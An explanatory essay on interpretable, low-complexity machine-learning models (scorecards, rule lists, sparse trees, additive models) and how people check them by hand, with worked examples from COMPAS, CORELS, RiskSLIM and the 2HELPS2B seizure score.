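# Low-complexity AI systems and manual error checking

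## What the argument claims

A low-complexity AI system has so few inputs, rules or weights that a person can follow its whole calculation. Examples include a medical score that adds up points for five symptoms and a short list of if-then rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Some researchers in machine learning and computer security recommend such systems for decisions that can injure people or take away their freedom, because a person can look for errors by hand. The checker compares the inputs with the records, redoes the arithmetic and questions the rules, without relying on another program to check the system.

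The argument depends on three claims: a person can check a simple system, a person who checks it finds its errors, and somebody corrects those errors before they do harm. Any one of these can fail while the other two hold, and the share of errors corrected is the product of the three success rates. Suppose, with invented figures, that a checker can reach 90% of the errors and notices 70% of those, and that the organisation corrects 80% of the noticed errors in time. Only about half of all errors are then corrected (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.5), even though the owners can truthfully describe the system as checkable.

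Whether a person can check a system depends first on its size. In AI Now Institute's *Phase two of military AI has arrived*, Heidy Khlaaf, who has led safety audits of AI-powered systems, argues that when a model draws on thousands of data points, nobody can sift through them to see whether an output is wrong. She concludes that putting a human in the loop is not always a meaningful safeguard. Small models can be harder to build. Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a good small model takes more computation and more knowledge of the field than a large one, and that one of her collaborators spent months trying to build a scoring system by hand. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) favours readable models but warns that scores a physician can compute by hand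 may do poorly on complex data.

Finding the errors takes time, and the checker may still miss some. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) had 1,000 people run models by hand. As the calculations got longer, the participants took more time and made more mistakes.

Correcting an error requires a person with the authority and the motive to act. Rudin points out that a prisoner may serve years because of a mistake in a risk score, while the company that sold the score loses nothing. Correction also requires time between the output and its effect, which some uses do not allow. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, a paper from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, consider sending suspicious inputs to a human for inspection, but note that this is impossible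 by definition in a fully autonomous car.

### A model with three rules

Courts in the United States use a commercial risk score called COMPAS in bail and parole decisions. It takes in more than 130 factors, and its owner keeps the formula secret. Rudin sets beside it a list that a program called CORELS derived from Florida arrest records:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
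2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This model's three input variables, called features, are age, sex and number of prior offences. It is based on tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns. Each column has its own meaning, whereas a single pixel in a photograph means almost nothing alone. To check the prediction for a 22-year-old woman with two prior offences, a lawyer sees that the first rule does not apply to her and that the second does, and that the second rule predicts "arrest".

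COMPAS, by contrast, is a black box. Rudin uses the term both for a model too complicated for anyone to follow and for a model that its owner keeps secret, and she suspects that COMPAS is only secret. Its documentation suggests a formula that people could understand if the company published it. A defence lawyer can't check even a simple formula without seeing it, so checking requires access as well as simplicity.

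Rudin reports that the two models have similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. This finding is part of a wider dispute over accuracy. Researchers often compare models by their AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. For example, suppose police later arrest two of four people, and the list predicts arrest for one of those two and nobody else. There are four ways to pair an arrested person with one who stayed free. The list ranks two of these pairs correctly and ties on the other two, which count half each, so its AUROC is 0.75.

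That figure measures how well a model ranks people but does not show which rule produced the ranking. Lipton (2016) makes this point about race in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, arguing that accuracy and AUROC offer little assurance that a model behaves acceptably, so people who want fair decisions often ask for models they can read.

### What to count

The simplest measure of complexity is the number of parts in a model. Rudin counts the rules in a rule list, the end points of a decision tree, and the features with nonzero points in a scorecard. She argues for keeping the count low on the grounds that people can handle only about seven items at once, give or take two.

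Lipton turns the count into a test of simulatability. A model passes if a person can take the input data and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in a reasonable time. Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, still sort models by a version of this test. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks human limits keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. By this standard, no family of models is inherently readable. A linear model with thousands of features, an unwieldy rule list or a very deep tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

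Lipton also distinguishes a model's total size from the work of producing one prediction, which can be small even in a large decision tree. Slack and colleagues measure this work by counting every arithmetic and logical operation. In one of their trees, an input that reaches its answer after five branchings takes 17 operations, and an input that needs ten takes 32, however many other branches the tree has. Rudin describes a loan model with hundreds of grounds for refusal, any one of which is enough. A rejected applicant needs to see only the ground that applied, perhaps "at least four bad past trades", and can check it in a minute. A regulator who wants to know whether any of the grounds is wrong has to read them all. Because the same model can be much easier for an applicant to check than for a regulator, anyone who claims that a system is simple enough to check should specify which check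 they mean.

These counts don't include the training. Rudin estimates that even for a fairly small dataset, there are so many possible rule lists that a laptop might need until the end of the universe to try them all. CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them without testing them, and it finished the Florida search in under a minute. A person who reads the three rules checks the result of that search but learns nothing about how it was done. For most purposes this is enough, because a bad rule is equally easy to see whatever process produced it.

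The software around a model is a more serious gap. Berghoff and colleagues warn that the programming frameworks developers use may contain bugs or back doors, and that an attacker can alter a model's inputs or outputs without changing the model itself. Even if the three rules contain no errors, the court's computer may therefore run something different.

### Four kinds of error

What a hand check can find depends on where the error lies.

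Rudin notes that typing errors are common in COMPAS questionnaires and have sometimes decided bail. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, independently of one another, the chance that a form with 130 entries contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. For a form with three entries, it is about 3%. This is a strong argument for small models, though each entry also carries more weight in them. If a clerk types "2" instead of "1" for the prior offences of a 22-year-old woman, the Florida list's prediction changes from "no arrest" to "arrest". The checker needs the court file to find this error, because reading the rules does not reveal it.

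The arithmetic or the code may also be wrong, so that the computer's answer departs from the model's own rules. Hand checking works best on this kind of error. Slack and colleagues imagine a defence attorney who recalculates a client's risk score. If the attorney's answer differs from the computer's, one of the two answers is wrong. The comparison can even expose a fault in the surrounding software, at least for the cases somebody recalculates.

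Third, the model may have learned a wrong rule from its data. Lipton retells a case from Rich Caruana and colleagues, whose pneumonia model gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death. Those patients did die less often in the records, but only because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive. Redoing the arithmetic would not reveal the problem, nor would testing the model on more records from the same hospitals, because those records contain the same pattern. A reader who knows medicine would question the rule about asthma, provided the model includes it in a form they can read.

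Finally, a sound rule may not fit a particular case. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which the judge is supposed to weigh separately. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. If the model were published, they could see the omission, but they would still have to decide how much it matters for the defendant in front of them, because the model has no rule for that.

Comparing manual checking with formal verification, which uses computers to prove properties of systems, explains why the last two are so much harder to catch. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) lists what any such proof requires: a description of the system, a description of its environment and a precise statement of what the system should do. A person checking by hand needs the same things. When the system is simple, the checker has a clear description of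 it, which is most of what they need to catch bad arithmetic, but they have to supply knowledge of the hospital or the courtroom themselves.

### From computer security to AI

The idea that small designs are safer because people can inspect them is older than modern machine learning. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight design principles for protecting information in computers. One of them, economy of mechanism, is to keep protection mechanisms as simple and small as possible. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* restates this as the claim that a simpler design is easier to test and validate. Saltzer and Schroeder argued more specifically that a flaw that lets an intruder in does not show up in normal use, because ordinary users never try forbidden ways of getting access. Somebody therefore has to inspect the software line by line,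 which works only if the software is short.

The asthma rule fits this reasoning well, because it too causes no visible trouble in routine testing and does its damage when circumstances change. However, a security mechanism has a fairly definite job, to let in authorised users and nobody else, and an inspector can check each line against that job. A model that predicts arrests has no such standard for each of its rules, only a record of how often the model was right.

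Berghoff and colleagues apply the principle to AI, mainly to neural networks, which have far too many possible inputs to test them all. Even LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits from images of 28 by 28 pixels, has 2⁶²⁷² possible inputs, a number with almost 1,900 digits. Its training data covers only a tiny fraction of them. Since nobody can interpret such a network's weights, a back door planted in the training data can be detected only when the network behaves wrongly. Berghoff and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign reader that works normally, except that it mistakes a stop sign with a yellow note stuck on it for a speed limit of 100.

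They propose two remedies for safety-critical uses. Developers should make the AI system as small as the required performance allows and, where possible, split it into modules, giving each core function a small model that someone can check and verify. They acknowledge that readable models cannot compete with deep networks in image and speech recognition, so even the smallest adequate model may have millions of weights. The checking they have in mind also relies mostly on software tools for explanation and verification, and a person working by hand could check only much smaller models.

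Even if each module of a system passes a check, the modules can still fail when combined. Engineers have theories for combining verified parts of a digital circuit. Seshia and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nothing equivalent existed for AI-based systems, and advised stating requirements for the system as a whole, such as the minimum distance a car must keep from other objects.

### Reading a model or explaining it

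Many developers instead keep the black box and add a second program that explains its outputs. Two popular tools are LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case, and SHAP, which divides a prediction into a contribution from each feature. Rudin's central distinction is between these after-the-fact explanations and a model that people can read directly, where the calculation itself is the explanation.

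She argues that explanations of a black box "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the original model on every input, it would be a readable model with the same outputs, and no one would need the black box. So the explanation must differ on some inputs, and the user cannot tell which. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten. A checker who finds something odd also has to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

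Even if an approximation matches all of a model's outputs, it may not show how the model works, because two models can reach the same answers from different features. Rudin gives the example of ProPublica, a news organisation that built a linear model to approximate COMPAS, found that race mattered in the linear model, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so an approximation can use race even if the original uses only age and criminal history. In Rudin's view, ProPublica had found a property of its own model and attributed it to COMPAS. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) concludes that people who contest a decision by challenging a LIME or SHAP explanation are challenging an approximation of the model, not the model itself.

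An explanation that doesn't imitate the whole model can be exactly right about a single case and still not help the user predict others. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves this for tabular data. Suppose a user knows only what type of model is in use, say a decision tree. Seeing the prediction for one case rules out every tree that disagrees with it, and seeing the explanation may rule out more. The explanation counts as informative only if the remaining trees can label other cases in fewer ways than before. For trees of unlimited size, SHAP fails this test even when its values are exactly right. A rejected loan applicant may learn precisely how much each feature contributed, but every pattern of decisions that was possible for the next hundred applicants is still possible. If the user knows that the tree is shallow, the same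 SHAP values are informative.

This supports Rudin's position but also softens it. Explanations work when the model is already simple, but "simple" here can mean a limit on a tree's depth or on how sharply a model's output changes, which is a looser requirement than being short enough to read. Explanations of black boxes can also be useful in practice. Günther and colleagues see less of a problem when programmers use them to explore data or debug code. Rudin describes a network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", printed on images from mobile machines, and grants that even an after-the-fact explanation would have exposed this. Such explanations can point a checker towards an error, but one that reveals no error is not evidence that the model has none.

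## How models small enough to check are built

People can read a model directly, instead of relying on an explanation of it, only if someone can build one that is both short and accurate. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) traces the practice of writing such models by hand back to at least 1928, when Ernest Burgess gave prisoners between 0 and 21 points for their criminal history and background to predict who would do well on parole. A later example is CHADS₂, which estimates stroke risk in patients with an irregular heartbeat. A panel of experts gave one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke.

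Scorecards add small whole-number points for a few features and convert the total into a risk. Ustun and Rudin (2016) explain in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* that when a handmade scorecard predicts badly, its makers cannot tell whether they chose the wrong points or whether no scorecard of that size would do better. Researchers have therefore written programs that search for the most accurate model of a given form and maximum size, ideally with a proof that no better one exists. The proof matters because failing to find an accurate simple model is weak evidence that none exists if the search was careless.

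### Why rounding a larger model fails

An ordinary regression gives each feature a fractional weight, and a computer finds the best weights by adjusting them slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. This doesn't work for a scorecard, because its points are whole numbers and each feature is either included or left out. The number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the number of features. One of Ustun and Rudin's datasets has 36 features for predicting whether an American earns more than $50,000. There are 376,992 ways to choose five of them, and if each can have any whole number of points from −5 to 5 except zero, there are about 38 billion possible scorecards. Trying them all would mean scoring 32,561 people with each one. Finding the best scorecard is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently.

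The traditional shortcut is to fit a regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and then round the rest. Liu and colleagues give an example with the weights 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, which round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Rounding makes the first two features count the same, although the first had counted for far more. The last three features together had added 0.85 to a person's score, almost as much as the second feature alone, but add nothing after rounding. The weights were also too small before rounding, because a penalty strong enough to remove most features also shrinks the remaining weights.

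Pruning a set of rules can go wrong in a similar way. Rudin notes that programs that add conditions one at a time and then remove the unhelpful ones might end up with 200 conditions when five would have been just as accurate. A person could check those five in minutes, so a poor search can make a problem look too complex to check by hand when it is not.

### Scorecards

Ustun and Rudin's program, RiskSLIM, searches directly among whole-number scorecards. It looks for the points that minimise

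(1/n) Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C₀k

Here n is the number of people in the training data, and Σ sums the expression after it over all of them. For person i, yᵢ is +1 if the event happened and −1 if it didn't, and sᵢ is the person's total points, including a constant that everybody gets. C₀ is the penalty for each of the k features with nonzero points. The user also sets the allowed range of points, such as whole numbers from −5 to 5.

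The first term is the average logistic loss, which is large when the model is confidently wrong. A total of 2 for someone who did have the event adds a loss of 0.13, while a total of −2 for the same person adds 2.13. The total s becomes a probability through the formula

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

so that totals of 0, 1 and 2 mean risks of 50%, 73% and 88%. Each extra point multiplies the odds of the event by about 2.7. In practice nobody needs the formula, because the scorecard comes with a table of totals and risks.

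To find the minimum, RiskSLIM approximates the curved loss with flat planes that touch it from below. The planes never rise above the loss, so the lowest point on the surface they form sets a limit that no scorecard can beat. The program divides the possible point values into regions and solves an easier problem in each, allowing fractional points. It discards any region whose limit is worse than the loss of the best scorecard found so far, and adds a new plane whenever a solution has only whole numbers. If the best scorecard's loss equals the limit, that scorecard is provably optimal. In a test with 20 features and 50,000 artificial cases, an older method of this type still had a poor answer after six hours. RiskSLIM found a good scorecard in nine minutes and the best one in just under four hours.

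Users can add their own requirements, such as a limit of five features or a rule that the model may include "male" or "female" but not both. If the provably best scorecard under those requirements is inaccurate, users know the requirements are too strict for this kind of model.

Ustun and Rudin compared RiskSLIM with three common shortcuts on six public datasets, allowing at most five features per model. The first shortcut rounds each weight, the second scales all the weights so that the largest becomes 5 and then rounds them, and the third gives each chosen feature one point, positive or negative. The table shows results for three of the datasets. The first number is the AUROC on data not used to build the model, and the second is the calibration error, the average gap between the predicted and observed risk.

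| Prediction | Rounding | Stretching, then rounding | One point each | RiskSLIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam email | 0.620; 15.0% | 0.875; 29.5% | 0.861; 33.4% | 0.928; 11.7% |
| Rearrest after prison | 0.555; 7.3% | 0.692; 24.2% | 0.698; 21.8% | 0.699; 2.4% |
| Breast cancer | 0.832; 10.5% | 0.846; 16.2% | 0.842; 8.5% | 0.843; 5.0% |

For spam, plain rounding left only one feature in the final model. For rearrest, scoring one point per feature ranks people as well as the optimised scorecard does, but the risks it gives are off by an average of 22 percentage points. A judge could compare two defendants' risk equally well with the cruder score, but would be badly misled by its percentages. Redoing the addition would not reveal the error, because the arithmetic is correct.

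Ustun and Rudin acknowledge that the shortcuts in their comparison leave out the human judgement that goes into real scorecards. RiskSLIM was also limited to 20 minutes per problem, and it proved its answer optimal on only two of the six datasets. On the spam dataset, another scorecard might still reduce the quantity above by up to 28%.

Liu and colleagues' FasterRisk gives up the proof of optimality in exchange for speed. It works in three steps:

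1. It adds features one at a time, keeping the ten best partial models at each stage, and allows fractional weights.
2. It swaps single features in and out to collect other models that are nearly as good.
3. It multiplies each model's weights by up to 20 different numbers, rounds the results one weight at a time, and keeps the version with the lowest loss.

The multiplication deals with the rounding problem described above. Multiplying the six weights in the example by about 3.45 gives 5.0, 3.0, 2.9, 1.6, 0.8 and 0.5, which round to 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1. All six features stay in the model and roughly keep their relative weights. In Ustun and Rudin's tests, scaling up the weights ruined the calibration because it inflated everyone's total. FasterRisk avoids this by dividing the total by the same multiplier before converting it into a risk. The user sees only whole-number points and a risk table,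 so the extra step does not make the scorecard harder to check.

RiskSLIM hit a 15-minute time limit on a credit dataset for any model with more than one feature, and on the COMPAS data for any model with more than two. FasterRisk finished within minutes and had a higher AUROC, even when RiskSLIM had an hour. Some of that advantage comes from the multipliers, which let FasterRisk search many scorecards that RiskSLIM's formula excludes.

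FasterRisk also returns many scorecards instead of one. They are a sample of the Rashomon set, which is all the models of a given kind whose error is close to the lowest achievable. Two of the scorecards for judging whether a breast lesion is malignant share four of their five features. The fifth is an oval shape in one and an age of 45 or over in the other, and their AUROCs on new data are 0.853 and 0.859. Because the two perform almost equally well, a radiologist can reject the one that makes less medical sense while losing almost no accuracy.

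A hospital can also keep the form its staff already use and change only the points. Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment*, did this for an 18-item checklist that nurses at Johns Hopkins hospitals fill in every shift. They required every weight to be zero or more and, within categories such as age, a more serious level to count at least as much as a milder one. The AUROC rose from 0.86 to 0.90. But the new weights are fractions, which makes the sum harder to do at the bedside. Being aged 60 to 69, for example, used to add 1 point and now adds 0.6. Patients fell in fewer than 1% of hospital stays, so the researchers mostly defined "high risk" by how many special precautions the nurses had taken. The new score is therefore better at predicting whom nurses treated as high-risk, which may not be quite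 the same as predicting who would fall.

### A worked example: the 2HELPS2B seizure score

Many seizures in intensive care cause no visible convulsions, and only an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, reveals them. *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* cites a review of more than 20,000 critically ill adults with suspected seizures. Continuous monitoring found hidden seizures, or a prolonged state of seizure, in about 16% of them. But hospitals cannot monitor everyone for days. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* notes that the recordings are laborious and costly, and that where equipment is scarce, monitoring some patients for a long time may prevent others from being monitored at all.

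Ustun and Rudin worked with Massachusetts General Hospital to build a scorecard for this problem with RiskSLIM, and Struck and colleagues published it in 2017. Its name, 2HELPS2B, is a reminder of its six items:

| Letters | Item | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 2H | A rhythmic or repeating pattern faster than 2 hertz (twice a second) | 1 |
| E | Isolated epileptiform discharges (spikes typical of epilepsy) | 1 |
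| L | Repeating or rhythmic discharges on one side of the brain, or repeating discharges on both sides independently | 1 |
| P | "Plus" features: extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of the pattern | 1 |
| S | An earlier seizure | 1 |
| 2B | Brief rhythmic discharges that resemble a very short seizure | 2 |

The constant in this scorecard is −3, so the risk is 1 / (1 + e^(3 − points)):

| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
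|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of seizure | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | over 95% |

Suppose a woman had a seizure before she came to hospital, and her EEG shows discharges that repeat 2.5 times a second over the left side of her brain, with none of the other features. She gets one point for the earlier seizure, one for the one-sided pattern and one for its speed, which gives a total of 3 and a risk of 50%. A colleague can verify the sum in seconds. But if the person reading the EEG had mistakenly measured the pattern at 1.8 times a second, the total would be 2 and the risk 27%. To catch that error, the colleague would have to check the recording itself, which takes training and more time.

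Doctors can use a score from an initial EEG to decide how long to keep monitoring a patient. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested the score on 670 routine EEGs recorded between 2018 and 2023 in an intensive care unit in Taiwan. Seizures were most frequent in patients whose recordings showed seizure activity or brief rhythmic discharges, which fits the score's two points for such discharges. An earlier seizure was the most common risk factor.

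That supports the choice of items more than it supports the percentages. Doctors had ordered over three-quarters of the Taiwanese EEGs because of seizures or unexplained changes in consciousness. The constant of −3 reflects how common seizures were among patients in the original data, so a hospital that records a different mix of patients may need a different constant, even if all the points are right.

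It is also unclear how much patients gain from better-targeted monitoring. *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* describes a Swiss trial in which 364 patients received either 30 to 48 hours of continuous EEG or two 20-minute recordings. Continuous EEG detected more abnormal activity, but after six months about the same number of patients had died in each group.

Researchers have begun to apply the score to other questions. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* examines whether it is related to slow awakening after sedation and to death in hospital. The score's risk table does not apply to those outcomes, and a doctor who checked only the addition of the points would not notice this.

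### Rule lists

A scorecard adds up evidence, so it cannot easily express a condition such as "two or three earlier offences, but only for people aged 21 to 23". A rule list can, because it is made of if-then rules that a user tries in order until one applies. CORELS, the program behind the Florida list for predicting rearrest, was introduced by Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*. It minimises

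share of training cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

where λ is a penalty that the user sets. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it reduces the error by more than one percentage point.

The program starts with a large stock of possible conditions, often hundreds, and builds lists from them one rule at a time. It can reject whole families of lists at once because the first rule that applies decides the case, so no later rule can undo an earlier rule's mistakes. Suppose the best complete list so far has a score of 0.35, counting errors and penalties, and the program then tests a pair of opening rules that together misclassify 34% of all cases. With a penalty of 0.01 for each rule, any list that begins with this pair scores at least 0.36, so the program can drop them all. If there are 150 conditions to choose from, this one comparison rules out more than three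 million ways to add just three more rules to the pair.

Angelino and colleagues prove several other shortcuts:

- With λ at 0.01, a rule that applies to fewer than 1% of the cases cannot belong to the best list, because removing it would save more in penalties than it could cost in errors.
- For the same λ, the best list never has more than 50 rules. A list with no rules at all, which predicts the more common outcome for everyone, is wrong at most half the time.
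- If the same conditions appear in several orders, the program needs to keep only the most accurate order. Without this shortcut, it could not solve most problems of a realistic size.
- If two people have identical features but different outcomes, every possible list gets at least one of them wrong, so the program can count that error in advance.

On datasets with thousands of cases, CORELS usually found the best list in seconds and took up to about ten minutes to prove that no better list existed. On the Florida data, it returned the three rules printed earlier.

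A rule list is "optimal" here if no other list built from the same conditions has a better combination of errors and length on the same training data. Each rule predicts whatever happened to most of the people it covers. Angelino and colleagues caution that such lists do not show causes and do not account for how much worse some mistakes may be than others. A provably optimal list could therefore still contain a rule as dangerous as the pneumonia model's rule about asthma, and a person would still have to object to it.

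### Sparse decision trees

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, and each answer leads to another question or to a prediction at an end point, called a leaf. A sparse tree has only a few leaves. The quantity to minimise is almost the same as for rule lists:

share of training cases the tree gets wrong + λ × number of leaves

The standard method for growing trees, CART, dates from 1984 and does not minimise this or any other overall quantity, as Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. It is greedy, meaning that it picks the question that best separates the cases at each step, does the same within each of the two resulting groups, and never revises an earlier choice. For example, a machine might fail exactly when one of its two valves is open and the other is closed, with all four combinations equally common. Asking about the first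 valve alone does not help predict failure, since half the machines fail whether it is open or closed, and the same is true of the second valve. A greedy program therefore has no basis for choosing either question, although together they predict every failure.

An optimal search does consider such pairs. For each group of cases, it compares the loss from stopping with the loss from the best possible split, which includes the penalty and the lowest-loss subtree on each side. It finds these subtrees the same way, down to a maximum depth. It can skip splitting a group if removing all of the group's errors would not make up for the penalty.

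Search time depends on the size of the tree. Rudin writes that programs can now find accurate sparse trees in seconds or minutes, even for large datasets, and can sometimes list every good one. Upadhya and Cohen (2026) are more cautious in *Literati*, calling the search tractable for trees of limited depth on datasets of moderate size. Most programs also save time by considering only some of the possible cut-off values, such as a handful of ages instead of every age in the data. They then find the best tree with those cut-offs, but a better one may exist with others. The limit on depth matters least to people who want to check a tree by hand, because they need a shallow one anyway.

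Literati makes trees more compact by allowing more complicated questions. An ordinary tree needs two questions to separate people under 25 or over 70 from everyone else, while a Literati tree needs only one. On 24 real datasets, Literati was more accurate than the best existing tree methods. Because each question can contain several cut-offs, the number of questions is a poor guide to how hard the tree is to check. Upadhya and Cohen therefore add a separate penalty for every cut-off and let the user limit how many a question may have.

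*MotherTree* (Wang and Johansson, 2026) describes a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, trained on a huge number of artificial datasets. Given a new table of data, the transformer produces a complete tree in a single pass, without a new search for each problem. The trees in the paper's tests were at most five questions deep, so a person has to answer at most five questions to check one case, but has to read up to 31 questions and 32 leaves to check the whole tree.

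One method uses a black-box model to build readable decision trees. It was tested on 64 tasks, using between 100 and 1,000 training examples. With 100 examples, its average AUROC was about 0.07 higher than that of a method that trains the same kind of tree from scratch. Overall, it performed about as well as other tree methods, including optimal search, but it cannot prove that no better tree of that size exists.

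### Additive models

Some relationships are awkward to capture with a few points or questions. Rudin observes that a linear model has to let risk rise or fall steadily with age, although the risk of rearrest should fall and then level off. An additive model replaces the single weight for each feature with a curve:

score = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

where x₁ might be a person's age and f₁ the curve that turns any age into a number of points. A scorecard that gives 1 point from age 45 and 3 more from age 60 is already a very small additive model, whose curve for age has two steps.

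The best-known program of this type is the explainable boosting machine, which Microsoft Research developed. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes how it works. The program begins with a rough prediction for everyone and measures how far off it is. It then takes the first feature, say age, and fits a very small decision tree that predicts those errors from age alone. It adds a small part of the tree's output to the curve for age, recalculates the errors and moves on to the next feature. After the last feature, it returns to the first, and it often repeats this cycle hundreds or thousands of times.

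Fitting the features in turn, in small steps, keeps the program from attributing a pattern entirely to one feature when two share it, such as age and years of work experience. Next, the program looks for pairs of features that matter in combination and adds a term for each useful pair, which a person can view as a coloured grid. Finally, it repeats the process on different samples of the data and averages the curves to make them more stable. It stores each curve as a table of values. To make a prediction, it adds one entry from each table and converts the sum into a probability with the same formula as for a scorecard.

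Liyanage and Thayasivam's models took an average of 22 seconds to fit with standard settings on a small set of heart patients, four minutes on census incomes and almost eight minutes on credit card fraud. They also refitted the income model with a penalty for predicting high incomes at different rates for men and women. Sex dropped from the fourth most important feature to the tenth, while the AUROC barely changed. As with the two breast scorecards, several models could reach similar accuracy on the same data, so people could choose between them on other grounds. The penalty does not guarantee that sex no longer affects the predictions, because features such as occupation can carry some of the same information.

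A reader can check such a model one curve at a time to see whether each shape makes sense, which is how doctors can find a suspicious dip in risk. Recalculating a prediction is harder. Suppose a model has 30 features, each with a curve of 100 steps, and five pairs of features, each with a grid of 20 by 20 values. It contains 5,000 numbers, compared with six for 2HELPS2B. To check one patient's prediction, a person has to look up 35 of those numbers, most with several decimal places, and add them to the constant. This takes some minutes with printed tables and a calculator, and nobody could do it from memory at a bedside.

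## How a person checks a small model by hand

A person who checks a small model by hand can compare one case's inputs with the records, recalculate its output, and read the whole model for rules that make no sense. Each check needs different materials and knowledge, and may reveal errors that the other two miss.

### Checking the inputs of one case

To check inputs, a person needs the completed form, the documents that the entries came from, and the instructions for turning documents into entries. The formula isn't needed. How often this check finds something depends on the length of the form. Suppose a clerk gets each entry wrong with probability p, so that each is right with probability 1 − p. If the errors are independent, these chances multiply, and all n entries are right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one wrong entry is therefore

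1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1%, the formula gives the figures mentioned earlier, 73% for 130 entries and 3% for three. The table applies it to three tools that American courts use or could use.

| What the clerk fills in | Entries | Chance of an error at 1% | Chance of an error at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three-rule Florida list | 3 | 3% | 6% |
| Public Safety Assessment, a bail scorecard | 9 | 9% | 17% |
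| Answers behind the COMPAS score for violence | 26 | 23% | 41% |
| The whole COMPAS questionnaire | 137 | 75% | 94% |

*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) warns that with more than 100 questions, even a 1% error rate could put multiple wrong entries on almost every form. If errors are independent, though, only about 40% of forms with 137 entries would contain two or more at that rate.

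Real errors are not independent. A clerk who opens the wrong person's file gets most of the form wrong. If errors always spoiled a whole form, an error rate of 1% would make 1% of forms wrong, rather than the 73% expected if errors were independent. Some entries are also more reliable than others. Rudin and colleagues found only a few implausible ages in the COMPAS data, but they expect more mistakes in the records of people with many past crimes.

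An error matters only if it changes the score. In the Florida list, typing 5 prior offences instead of 6 changes nothing, because both are more than three. On a long questionnaire, many answers may not enter the score. In 2018, equivant (formerly Northpointe), the maker of COMPAS, responded to an article in *Science Advances* that described the tool as having 137 inputs. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* states that most of the 137 items measure a person's needs, such as help with finding work, and that the risk assessment has "six inputs only".

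In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin and colleagues answer that the violence score draws on up to 26 of the 137 items. Severson (2026), in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, lists five inputs for the score: current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of noncompliance, and problems with work or education. The two counts are compatible because one input can combine several answers. By Rudin and colleagues' count, the last three inputs combine 9, 5 and 12 answers. A clerk can get any of those answers wrong, so 26 is the better number to put into the formula.

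Even a person who finds a wrong entry may be unable to show that it matters. Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society of New York City, described such a case in Washington Monthly. Glenn Rodríguez had spent 26 years in prison for his part, at 16, in an armed robbery in which an employee died. He had gone ten years without a disciplinary infraction. In July 2016 the parole board refused to release him, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct.

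The official who completed the form had answered "yes" to question 19, which asks whether the person appears to have "notable disciplinary issues". Rodríguez could see that this did not fit his record. But the company keeps the weights secret, so he could not tell how much the answer counted. He asked other prisoners to show him their forms. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. Another man's "yes" was changed to "no" in a reassessment, and his score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale. The official then agreed in writing that Rodríguez's answer should change, but Rodríguez never received a new score. He went before the board again in January 2017 with the old one, and this time it released him anyway.

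If the company had published the points for each answer, Rodríguez could have looked up those for question 19 in a minute. The answer itself would still have been hard to check, because whether a person "appears" to have issues is an opinion that no file can confirm. An input is easy to check only if its definition is clear. For example, New York's version of COMPAS takes the official disciplinary record as a separate input, which a checker can compare with the prison's files.

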